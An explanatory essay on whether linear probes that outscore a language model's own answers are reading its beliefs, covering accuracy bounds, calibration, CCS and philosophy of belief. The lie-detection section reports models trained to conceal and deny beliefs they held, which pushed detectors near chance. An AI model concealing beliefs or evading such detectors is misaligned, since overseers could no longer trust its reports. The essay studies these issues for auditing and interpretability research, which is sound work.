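# Can a probe that is more accurate than a language model's own answers be reading the model's beliefs?

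## What a probe reads and why extra accuracy is a puzzle

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make a prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers for each word, which researchers with access to the model can inspect. A probe is a small, separate classifier that takes some of these numbers as input and predicts something about the text, such as whether a sentence is true. Some probes do this more accurately than the model does when asked directly.

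Suppose a model answers 100 true-or-false questions and gets 70 right. One probe gets 85 of the same questions right, and another gets all 100. Greater accuracy isn't necessarily better evidence that a probe reports what the model believes, because if the model has any false beliefs about these questions, a probe that reported its beliefs faithfully would get those questions wrong.

The model's 70% is its behavioural accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly when asked in a stated way. Surplus accuracy is the probe's accuracy minus the behavioural accuracy on the same questions, which is 15 points for the first probe and 30 for the imagined one. Because the surplus is a net figure, it doesn't show how many questions the probe and the model disagree on. On 100 questions, the 85% probe might be right on 15 of the model's 30 mistakes and agree with the model on everything else, giving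 15 disagreements. It might also be right on all 30 mistakes but wrong on 15 questions that the model answered correctly, giving 45 disagreements with the same surplus.

Gaps of this size occur in practice. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation (for example, 5.7 × 10² or 580). The best model, Qwen3-8B, was right 70.0% of the time, while a probe on its activations was right 98.88% of the time. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 50.00%, which is chance, and 96.44%. The gap can also depend on the questions. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that a probe on GPT-J, an early open model, beat the model's own answers by less than a point on yes-or-no questions taken from web searches (62.5% against 61.8%) but by more than twenty points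 on crowdsourced factual claims (71.0% against 50.4%).

### From a statement to an answer

A language model given the statement "Tripoli is a city in Libya" splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Meta's LLaMA 30b has sixty. Each layer updates every token's list, using that list and the lists of the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

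Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that information in such a model flows only forward through the sentence. The hidden states at "Tripoli" may contain information the model learned about the city in training, but they contain none from the later word "Libya", so they cannot reflect what this particular statement claims. If the model computes anything about the truth of the whole statement, it must do so at or after the final word, which is why most probes use the hidden state of the last token.

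After the last layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. If the prompt asks for a yes or a no, the answer depends on the logit margin *m*, which is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". Considering only those two words, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), so a margin of 0 gives 50% and a margin of 2 gives about 88%. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) point out in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that the margin is itself a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state, with weights the model learned in its own training.

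The amount of information in a hidden state partly explains how a probe can be more accurate than the model's answers. A yes-or-no answer is a single bit, while the hidden state behind it usually holds thousands of numbers. Any information the answer carries about whether the statement is true had to pass through hidden states first, so in principle some method of reading those states can always do at least as well as the answer. The remaining puzzle is how to interpret a method that does better.

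### Training a probe and testing it

Most probes are linear. If *h* is the hidden state, the probe computes a score *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* holds one weight for each number in *h* and *b* is a constant. It then converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 with the same formula as above, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). To find *w* and *b*, researchers run statements that people have labelled true or false through the language model and save the hidden state for each one. They then adjust *w* and *b* until the probe's output is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. This process doesn't change the language model, and the probe never receives the words of the statement.

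The probe's score and the logit margin are both weighted sums of a hidden state. The margin's weights come from training on text, whereas the probe's weights come from training on labels that mark which statements are true. The probe has therefore been trained on exactly this task, often with thousands of examples, while the model may have had no such training.

A probe with enough weights can fit its training statements by accident, so only its accuracy on other statements counts. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion" (true) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false). They trained probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann reconstructed this method with LLaMA 30b and one extra set of statements about capitals. Their last-layer probes scored between 72% and 87%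 on the original six topics.

A probe's accuracy depends heavily on how much the test statements differ from the training statements. Levinstein and Herrmann negated the scientific facts, giving statements like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Accuracy at the last layer fell from 82.6% to 40.8%, which is worse than guessing. The probes had evidently picked up something that goes along with truth in plain affirmative sentences but not elsewhere. Later experiments tend to use test statements that differ from the training data in more than topic. Villuri and colleagues asked models whether a conclusion follows from some premises, using 30 logical structures. They trained probes on 29 structures, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure.

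### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of items classified correctly under a chosen threshold, such as treating every score above 0.5 as true. AUC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, it misclassifies the true statement at 0.4 and the false one at 0.7, so its accuracy is four out of six, or 67%. The AUC is the share of true-false pairs in which the true statement scores higher. This is the case in eight of the nine pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUC is 0.89. If the threshold is lowered to 0.1, the probe classifies all six statements as true and its accuracy drops to 50%, but the AUC is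 still 0.89 because the order of the scores hasn't changed.

The extra accuracy of a probe is the difference between its accuracy and the model's, so its AUC is the wrong figure to use. In the logic test of Villuri and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 items. The correct answer was "no" for half of them, so the model's accuracy was exactly 50%. That should be compared with the probe's accuracy of 89.8% rather than its AUC of 0.964.

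### What would count as a belief

Here, a belief is an inner state that represents something as being so, helps guide the system's output, and can be wrong. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives a similar account. It describes an internal tag that the model relies on to work out what to write. The tag marks a sentence as true or false, or gives it a credence, which is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. The requirement that the model rely on the state in the way one relies on a belief is called use. A hidden state could carry excellent information about whether a statement is true without affecting anything the model writes. On this account it would not be a belief, however well a probe could decode it.

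Herrmann and Levinstein compare finding a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, but doesn't assume this about quantum computing. In the same way, whatever we take to be a model's beliefs should be mostly true on matters the model should know about. This is a reason to want a probe to be accurate on those matters, but not a reason to think that more accuracy is always better.

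Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. Sceptics such as Emily Bender and Murray Shanahan have argued that a model only predicts sequences of words and so has no view about what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides newer evidence from behaviour. Smolin and Wilder gave models 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three settings, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease. From some of the responses they inferred a single number for each case, the model's supposed credence, and used it to predict the other responses. The predictions ranked responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for highly capable models,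 and much less often for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether being predictable in this way is all there is to having a belief.

Their result gives some support for attributing beliefs to the strongest models, and rather less for attributing them to the small models used in most probing experiments. We can ask about probes without settling whether models have beliefs, because the question is conditional: if a model has beliefs, is a probe that is more accurate than the model's own answers reading them?

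### What counts as the model's own answer

A surplus also depends on what the probe is competing with. Researchers use at least six different things as the model's answer:

- Free text: the model writes a reply without restriction, and someone grades it.
- Forced choice: the experimenter permits only a few set answers, such as "yes" and "no", and takes the most probable.
- Many samples: the model answers the same question over and over with some randomness, and the experimenter examines the whole collection.
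- Token probabilities: the experimenter multiplies together the probabilities that the model gives to each token of a candidate answer, sometimes with a correction for length.
- P(True): the experimenter shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and records the probability of the word "True", a method that goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022).
- Logit margin: the experimenter records the raw score for "yes" minus the raw score for "no", before the model settles on either.

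Different ways of measuring a model's answers can give different results, even on the same questions. In a logic test by Villuri and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 84.8% in free text and 94.3% in forced choice. A probe can also outperform several of these measures at once. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which trivia answers from a Mistral model were correct. A probe on the hidden state at the answer itself ("Hartford", in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut) reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for P(True) and 0.75 for the best score they built from the model's output logits.

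### Four explanations, and what hangs on them

A probe may be more accurate than a model's own answers because the model knows things it doesn't express. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) say a model has hidden knowledge when scores from its internals rank answers better than any score from its outputs. Another explanation is that the probe combines information in the hidden states into a judgment the model never made. The probe may also detect truth regardless of what the model holds true, since its training labels reflect what people know about the world and may not match what the model has learned, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) observe in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. Finally, researchers may be reading the model's answers badly, in which case a better reading of the outputs would close most of the gap.

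A probe that does well could be following either whether an answer is correct or whether the model judges it to be correct. These are hard to tell apart on ordinary data because, as Lu (2026) notes in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, correct answers are usually also the ones the model judges to be correct when asked. Only cases where the two conflict can show which one the probe follows.

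This puzzle matters most to people who want to detect dishonesty. When probes were first found to be more accurate than models' answers, some researchers concluded that models "lie", an inference that Liu and colleagues questioned. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. Suppose a model believes a false claim from its training data about which country a town is in, and repeats it. A probe that detects truth will disagree with the model, and anyone who treats that disagreement as a sign of lying will mistake a sincere error for dishonesty. If the probe's extra accuracy instead comes from knowledge the model doesn't express, the disagreement is worth investigating. And if the extra accuracy arises only because the model's answers were read badly, an auditor may not need to examine the model's internals at all.

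How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that it does not believe it has a certain harmful goal. A detector that tracks something merely correlated with lying can be useful under the weak hope, but the strong hope requires a detector that tracks belief. To test the strong hope, they trained 13 models to conceal things, and checked in the models' written reasoning that the models held the beliefs they went on to deny. Detectors that used hidden states or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt had told the model to lie. On the models trained to conceal, the median fell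 to between 0.50 and 0.65, where guessing would score 0.50.

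## How accurate a faithful reader of beliefs can be

A faithful probe would report a model's false beliefs along with its true ones, so its accuracy would equal the model's belief accuracy, the share of items on which the model's belief is true. Belief accuracy may differ from behavioural accuracy, because a model might give answers it doesn't believe. A probe misreads the model on an item when its verdict differs from the model's belief, whether or not the verdict is true. If the probe's accuracy differs from the belief accuracy, the share of items it misreads must be at least as large as the difference.

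### Yes-or-no beliefs

Suppose the model believes each statement in a test to be true or believes it to be false, and the probe classifies each one as true or false. Because there are only two possible answers, the belief and the classification agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. The probe therefore misreads a belief only when one of the two is right and the other is wrong.

Let *x* be the share of items on which the probe is right and the belief wrong, and *y* the share on which the belief is right and the probe wrong. If *p* is the probe's accuracy and *a* is the belief accuracy, then *p* − *a* = *x* − *y*, since items on which both are right count equally towards both figures. The share of misreadings is *x* + *y*. Neither *x* nor *y* can be negative, so their sum is at least as large as the gap between them:

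*x* + *y* ≥ |*x* − *y*| = |*p* − *a*|

Suppose a model has true beliefs about 800 of 1,000 statements and false beliefs about the other 200. A probe that is right about 900 of the statements must be right about at least 100 of those 200. Its output on those 100 is the opposite of what the model believes, so it misreads at least 100 beliefs. A probe that is right about all 1,000 statements misreads all 200 false beliefs.

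| Probe | Both right | Belief right, probe wrong | Belief wrong, probe right | Both wrong | Misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, fewest misreadings | 800 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 90% accurate, most misreadings | 700 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 300 |
| 80% accurate, fewest misreadings | 800 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 80% accurate, most misreadings | 600 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 400 |
| Perfect | 800 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

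Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) published the same limits in *Beyond accuracy* to compare how people and image-recognition networks classify pictures. Two deciders with accuracies *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ agree on at most 1 − |*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ| of the items and on at least |*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ − 1|. If the model's beliefs are one of the deciders, the lower limit on agreement becomes an upper limit on misreadings, which gives the 300 and the 400 in the table. Geirhos and colleagues count two deciders as agreeing whenever both are wrong. On a question with four options, the probe and the model can give different wrong answers, so this count may miss some misreadings, but the minimum of |*p* − *a*| still holds.

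The minimum can understate the problem, because the extra correct verdicts must all come from misreading false beliefs. A probe that is more accurate than the beliefs misreads at least (*p* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) of the false ones, which for the 90% probe is half of the 200. If 95% of a model's beliefs are true and a probe scores 99%, the probe might misread only 4% of all the statements, but it would misread at least four out of every five false beliefs. Anyone using the probe to find the model's sincere mistakes would miss most of them.

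In the number comparisons of Yuchi and colleagues, Qwen3-8B answered 70.0% correctly and a probe got 98.88% right. If the model's beliefs were only as accurate as its answers, the probe misread its beliefs about at least 28.88% of the comparisons, including about 96% of its false beliefs. If the probe was a faithful reader, the model had true beliefs about 98.88% of the comparisons but still answered many of them wrongly. The two accuracy figures are consistent with both possibilities and with anything in between.

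### Matching accuracy is not fidelity

A perfectly faithful probe must be exactly as accurate as the model's beliefs, but matching their accuracy doesn't prove that a probe is faithful. In the fourth row of the table, the probe and the model's beliefs are both right on 800 statements, yet the probe misreads 400 beliefs. It gives the right answer on all 200 statements the model is wrong about and the wrong answer on 200 that the model is right about, so the two kinds of misreading cancel out in the total.

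Comparing deciders item by item avoids this problem. Geirhos and colleagues used a score called error consistency, which discounts the agreement two deciders would reach by chance. The score is (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected from independent deciders with the same accuracies. In their experiments, different networks made mistakes on much the same pictures. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero in two of the three experiments.

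Of the probes in the table, the faithful 80% probe scores 1, the other 80% probe scores −0.25, and the perfect probe scores 0. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that the score is 0 whenever exactly one of two classifiers is perfect, whatever the accuracy of the other. The perfect probe agrees with the model on 80% of the statements only because 80% of the model's beliefs are true, and it would agree just as often with any other model that was right 80% of the time. Its score is therefore no evidence that it follows this model's beliefs from one statement to the next.

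Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items on which the reference classifier is right half the time. Here, that would mean 500 true beliefs and 500 false ones. A faithful probe would score 1 and a perfect detector of truth would score 0. If a probe copied some of its answers from the beliefs and reached the rest independently, its score would estimate the share it copied. The test needs many items. With 400 items and a true consistency of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide. The test also requires an independent way to tell which falsehoods the model believes, which is the hard part of any experiment on false beliefs.

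### When beliefs come in degrees

A model may be nearly certain of one statement and only lean towards another. A faithful reader of credences would report these degrees of confidence as numbers, which we would have to convert into true-or-false verdicts before calculating its accuracy. The obvious rule is to count a statement as held true if the model's credence in it is above 0.5 and held false if it is below.

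The accuracy of these verdicts depends on calibration. A model's credences are calibrated if 90% of the statements it gives credence 0.9 are true, 60% of those it gives 0.6 are true, and so on for every value. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) defines perfect calibration this way for yes-or-no classifiers. If a calibrated model has credence *c* in a statement, the verdict is right with probability *c* when *c* is above 0.5 and 1 − *c* when it is below. The expected accuracy is therefore the average of max(*c*, 1 − *c*) over the statements.

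Suppose a calibrated model believes 500 statements with probability 0.9 and another 500 with probability 0.6. A faithful reader would classify them all as true. On average, it would be right on 450 of the first group and 300 of the second, or 75% overall. The same calculation appears in statistics, but for error instead of accuracy. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that the lowest error rate any classifier can reach is the average of min(η, 1 − η), where η is the true probability that an item belongs to the "yes" class. In this example, that average is 25%.

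The 75% is an expected accuracy, so a faithful reader can score higher or lower on a particular batch of statements. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), a test of models on problems with exactly known probabilities, notes that expected accuracy can't exceed the limit set by the probabilities, but accuracy measured against one sample of outcomes can. If the 1,000 statements are independent, the standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points, so a faithful reader would rarely score above 78%. With only 100 statements it is about 4 points, and a score of 80% would not be unusual. The |*p* − *a*| bound, by contrast, holds exactly for every sample because it compares verdicts on the actual items in the test.

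This limit applies to a probe that reads the model's credences, and a probe can exceed it by reading something else. Ushio and colleagues point out that calibration is weaker than knowing the true probabilities, since even a constant prediction can be calibrated. If half the statements are true and a model gives every one of them a credence of 0.5, its credences are perfectly calibrated but uninformative about which statements are true. Verdicts drawn from them would be right half the time. A probe that picked up other information in the hidden states might still be right 90% of the time.

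*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a different kind of ceiling, based on how well anyone could predict the correct label from the full input. A hidden state is computed from the input, so it can't carry more information about the label than the input does. This ceiling is useful for interpreting a probe's score, but it may be far above the ceiling for a faithful reader. The correct label for "Tripoli is a city in Libya" depends only on what the sentence means and on the facts, so in principle a good enough classifier could label every such sentence correctly, even if the model under study had false beliefs about half of them.

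### When the credences are miscalibrated

The formula overstates accuracy when a model is overconfident. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.9 to a set of statements, and only 80% of them are true. The formula gives an expected accuracy of 90%, but the verdicts will be right 80% of the time. A faithful reader would still have to report 0.9. A probe that reported 0.8 would be better calibrated but would misstate the model's credence. So better calibration, like better accuracy, doesn't necessarily make a probe a better reader of beliefs.

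Credences can rank statements correctly and still be too high or too low overall. Suppose a model gives every true statement a credence of 0.7 and every false one 0.6, with equal numbers of each. A threshold of 0.5 classifies every statement as true, so the accuracy is 50%. The AUC is 1, though, because every true statement has a higher credence than every false one. Moving the threshold to 0.65 raises the accuracy to 100% without changing the credences.

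Herrmann and Levinstein suggest judging credences by a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives people the best expected score when they report their real credence. Under one such rule, the Brier score, the penalty for a credence *c* is (1 − *c*)² if the statement is true and *c*² if it is false. The model in this example incurs 0.09 for each truth and 0.36 for each falsehood, or 0.225 on average. Someone who knew nothing and reported 0.5 every time would incur 0.25. By this measure the model's credences are only slightly better than ignorance, whereas they are perfect when judged by how they rank the statements and no better than a coin toss when judged by the verdicts they give.

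This example considerably weakens the idea of a ceiling. If a model's beliefs are yes-or-no, a faithful reader has only one possible accuracy on a given test. If they are graded and miscalibrated, a reader can report every credence correctly and still score anywhere from 50% to 100%, depending on a threshold that comes from outside the model. With the threshold at 0.65, the reader labels a falsehood "false" even though the model's credence in it is above 0.5, so the verdict is not the model's own.

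Supervised training makes this choice of threshold without anyone noticing. When researchers fit a probe's weights and constant to labelled statements, they also adjust the point at which its output crosses 0.5, so a probe trained on this imaginary model would learn to separate 0.7 from 0.6. Training can also produce a probe that reverses a model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose only source of information is an uncle who is always wrong about stock prices. The forecaster makes excellent predictions by reversing everything the uncle says, but they are the opposite of what the uncle believes, and he buys stocks based on his own mistaken predictions.

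Levinstein and Herrmann use the uncle to show that a probe's probabilities need not be the model's credences. Training on the labels penalises the probe for inaccurate reports but does not penalise the language model. The probe will therefore convert whatever it finds into accurate probabilities, much as the forecaster does. The conversion can be as mild as a shift of threshold, which preserves the order of the credences, or as extreme as a reversal of that order.

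### Where accuracy is a fair requirement

The arithmetic so far uses an assumed value for belief accuracy, which researchers can't observe directly. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this problem by requiring accuracy only on questions where the model should have true beliefs and researchers know the answers.

If the model's beliefs are 99% accurate on easy questions, a probe that is right 70% of the time misreads at least 29% of the items and can't be a good reader. A probe that is right 99% of the time misreads at most 2%, because the probe and the beliefs are each wrong on only 1% of the items. High accuracy on easy questions therefore guarantees that a probe's verdicts nearly always match the model's beliefs. But a truth detector with no connection to those beliefs would match them just as closely, because the beliefs are almost always true there. The accuracy requirement is good for ruling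 out probes, but it does little to show which of the remaining ones read beliefs.

Attributing beliefs to language models is worthwhile partly because true beliefs would help explain why the models are good at many tasks. This is the reason for requiring any accuracy at all. Herrmann and Levinstein see little point in calling a model's internal marks of truth and falsity beliefs if they are mostly wrong and this doesn't affect its performance. They compare attributing beliefs to a model with interpreting an unknown language, a comparison that draws on the principle of charity. In Donald Davidson's version of the principle, an interpreter must start by assuming that most of a speaker's beliefs are true to make sense of them at all.

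In David Lewis's version of charity, an interpreter should attribute the beliefs that a person would reasonably have formed from the same evidence and training, including the mistaken ones. If nearly all the documents in a model's training data put a town in the wrong country, Lewis's interpreter would expect the model to believe the error. Davidson's principle also allows for the error, as an exception among mostly true beliefs, but gives less guidance about where to expect such exceptions.

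Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that a standard of reasonableness, like Lewis's, may be more appealing philosophically, but they choose accuracy because it is easier to test. It's hard to work out which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading much of the internet, and they also think true beliefs explain success better than merely reasonable ones do. They make an exception for models trained on curated or synthetic data, where researchers control the evidence and a standard of reasonableness might work better. For judging probes that are more accurate than a model's answers, this exception matters more than the general rule. Misleading evidence makes a model's beliefs differ from the truth, and a probe's accuracy can show whether it reads beliefs or detects truth only in cases where they differ.

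Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest including statements that the model couldn't reasonably be sure about, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way". Nobody can check the probe's answer, but if it gives the statement 0.95, either the model has a very odd belief or the probe is measuring something other than a credence. This test can expose false confidence, but a probe that gives 0.5 whenever it detects no useful signal will pass it.

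### Being able to be wrong

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets three conditions for a model's hidden states to represent a property of its input. The states must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for a state to misrepresent the property. A probe with a perfect score might seem to violate the last condition. If the state the probe reads is never wrong, perhaps that state can't be wrong, and so isn't a belief.

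Harding includes the condition because representations should help to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In one of Harding's examples, an imagined version of the language model BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher would change the hidden state so that probes classify the word as a noun, disturb other properties as little as possible, and check whether the model now accepts the sentence. If it does, the original state misrepresented the word. If the hidden states carried no information about nouns and verbs, they could not misrepresent the word as a verb, and the failure would need another explanation.

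Philosophers have an older reason for caring about error, which *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an online forum, illustrates with someone who sees a cow through a window at night and takes it for a horse. If what a mental state is about is simply whatever it correlates with, this person's state means "horse, or cow at night". The state is then correct, and nobody could ever mistake a cow for a horse. The dialogue's favoured remedy is to look at what a state is for. A heart's function is to pump blood even when it fails to, and a state that training has shaped to respond to horses can have the function of indicating horses even when it responds to a cow. A commenter objects that the error lies in the observer's predictions, because an observer who confidently expects a flashlight to reveal a horse is wrong, whatever the history of the state.

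Either way, the example shows a weakness in the usual method of choosing probes. Researchers often train several and keep the most accurate. Levinstein and Herrmann, for instance, kept the best of ten for each dataset and layer when they reconstructed Azaria and Mitchell's experiment. Suppose that one state in a model encodes its beliefs, which are true 80% of the time, and that another state, which does not encode beliefs, happens to match the labels 90% of the time. Researchers who choose by accuracy will keep a probe that reads the second state and discard one that reads the beliefs, because more of the beliefs are false.

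Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's condition redundant in the case of truth, because any state that marks statements as true or false can mark one incorrectly. Testing whether the model uses the state would also involve switching its marks.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the condition for a different reason. On Yetman's view, a representation doesn't explain success or failure by itself, because the result also depends on how the system uses it. A driver with a map that is right only about the highways will do perfectly well on the highways. Yetman adds that knowledge is surely a representational state, but it can't misrepresent, since nobody can know something false.

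The point about knowledge weakens the condition less than it seems to, because the underlying belief could have been false even though a state described as knowledge can't be. If someone knows that a shop is open, then the shop is open. But the same person could have been in much the same state of mind on a day when the shop had closed early, and would then have had a false belief.

For the same reason, a perfect score doesn't violate Harding's condition. A student who names every capital correctly in a quiz still has beliefs that could have been wrong, and may well have wrong beliefs about capitals that weren't in the quiz. A perfect score on a sample doesn't show that errors are impossible. A reader with no errors on 1,000 randomly chosen statements could still have an error rate of about 0.3% on statements of the same kind, and we can't infer its error rate on other kinds from that score.

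If a probe scores perfectly, it must have misread any false beliefs the model had about the test statements. It may have read every belief correctly if the model had no false ones. A probe's mistakes don't show that it is reading a state that can be wrong, because they may come from the probe's own training. Harding's condition concerns the model's state, and testing it requires changing that state and observing what the model does.

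### How a faithful reader can be more accurate than the answers

Surplus accuracy compares the probe with the model's answers, whereas the bound compares it with the model's beliefs. If *b* is the behavioural accuracy, the surplus divides into two parts:

*p* − *b* = (*p* − *a*) + (*a* − *b*)

The part *a* − *b* is how much more accurate the model's beliefs are than its answers, and a faithful probe would gain all of it. The part *p* − *a* can only come from misreadings. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and a probe scores 85%. If 85% of the model's beliefs are true, the probe may be perfectly faithful. If 78% are true, eight points of the surplus could come from faithful reading, but for the other seven the probe must misread at least 7% of the items. If only 65% are true, the probe must misread at least 20% of the items, which is more than the whole 15-point surplus. A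 model's beliefs could be less accurate than its answers if it had learned to repeat approved answers that it didn't believe.

A probe can faithfully read a model's beliefs and still be more accurate than the model's answers if the model believes more truths than it states. For example, a prompt might tell the model to lie, or the model might be imitating a writer who holds a common misconception. The probe's output would differ from the model's answers on these items because the model doesn't believe those answers.

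A faithful probe can also be more accurate than the model's answers when the model has graded beliefs and a badly placed threshold for answering "yes". If a model gives truths a credence of 0.7 and falsehoods 0.6, and answers "yes" to anything above 0.5, half its answers will be wrong on a test with equal numbers of each. A probe that reads the same credences faithfully and uses a threshold of 0.65 will be right every time. Something similar can happen with a real model's output scores. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to every item in the logic test of Villuri and colleagues, but its logit margin still ranked the items with an AUC of 0.887. The equation above can mislead in such cases. If holding a statement true just means having a credence above 0.5, the imaginary model's beliefs are no more accurate than its answers, so the equation attributes the probe's whole advantage to misreading, even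 though the probe has every credence right. For graded beliefs, the fair comparison is between the probe's numbers and the model's credences.

The remedies also differ. Moving the threshold to 0.65 would correct all of the imaginary model's answers without a probe, but it would not help with a model that gives a statement a probability of 0.05 and asserts it anyway.

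## The view that the surplus is knowledge the model does not express

One explanation of the surplus is that a model learns many facts in training but fails to express some of them in its answers, and a probe can still read those.

### A probe trained without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) made an early case for this view in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They worried that a model trained to imitate people would repeat their misconceptions, and that one trained to please human raters might state falsehoods the raters couldn't detect. Such a model might still work out what is true, because truth is useful for many tasks. They wanted to find what the model had worked out without telling the probe which statements were true, so that the method might also help with questions people can't answer.

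Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search or CCS, uses pairs of texts. For the question "Are cats mammals?", one text gives the answer "Yes" and the other gives "No", so exactly one of them is true. To stop the probe from simply detecting which word came last, the researchers subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. The probe then gives the two texts probabilities of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and training adjusts its weights to make this penalty small:

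(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is large when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a penalty of 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25. The formula doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups is the true one, so the researchers scored each CCS probe both ways round and kept the higher accuracy, which can't be below 50%.

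Across ten datasets and five models, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy and the models' own answers averaged 62.8%. The models' accuracy rose to 67.2% when Burns and colleagues shifted each model's threshold so that it gave both answers equally often. This shift accounts for about half of the surplus. Villuri and colleagues later raised one model's accuracy from 50% to 81% by fitting a single threshold. Burns and colleagues also trained a probe with labels on the same hidden states, and it reached 83.7%.

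Four points is a modest surplus. Burns and colleagues found a larger one in UnifiedQA when they began prompts with several wrongly answered questions. The model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models were unaffected. The probe used the part of UnifiedQA that processes the question. When the researchers used the part that writes the answer instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, much as the model's had. We would expect this if the model worked out the right answer while processing the question but lost it while writing the answer. However, models behaved in much the same way when the opening questions were answered correctly, so UnifiedQA may have been confused by an unfamiliar format rather than knowingly going along with the errors.

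Levinstein and Herrmann could not get CCS to work on simpler sentences. They tested it on LLaMA 30b with pairs such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Their probes had very low penalties but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, the probes gave the affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and the negated ones 0.04, although about half the sentences in each group were true. The probes had learned to detect the word "not", which, like truth, picks out exactly one sentence in every pair. Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent the probes from learning this, but it did not.

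Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better way of hiding the negation might make the method work on these sentences. Their deeper objection is that a probe can be consistent without tracking truth. The probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals 1, so a probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" could satisfy the formula just as well. Schouten and Bloem (2025) later reworked the method in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* so that it has an exact solution. The new version is about as accurate as CCS and more reliable, because it no longer depends on the random weights a probe starts with, but it could still track something other than truth.

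### Choosing among the model's own answers

Orgad and colleagues used probes trained with labels to look for cases where a model's hidden states favour the right answer but the model writes a wrong one. They had a Mistral model answer each question 30 times and then took the answer with the highest probe score. This would change accuracy little if the model already tended to write the answers its hidden states mark as correct. Accuracy did change little on trivia questions that the model usually got right, but it rose by as much as 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer, switched between a right answer and a wrong one, or gave more than ten different answers.

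These groups contain the model's worst failures, so any competent method of choosing among answers would have helped most there. Even so, the right answer was among the 30, and the probe could pick it out although the model showed no preference for it. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the model's tendency to produce likely words may override its tendency to give true answers.

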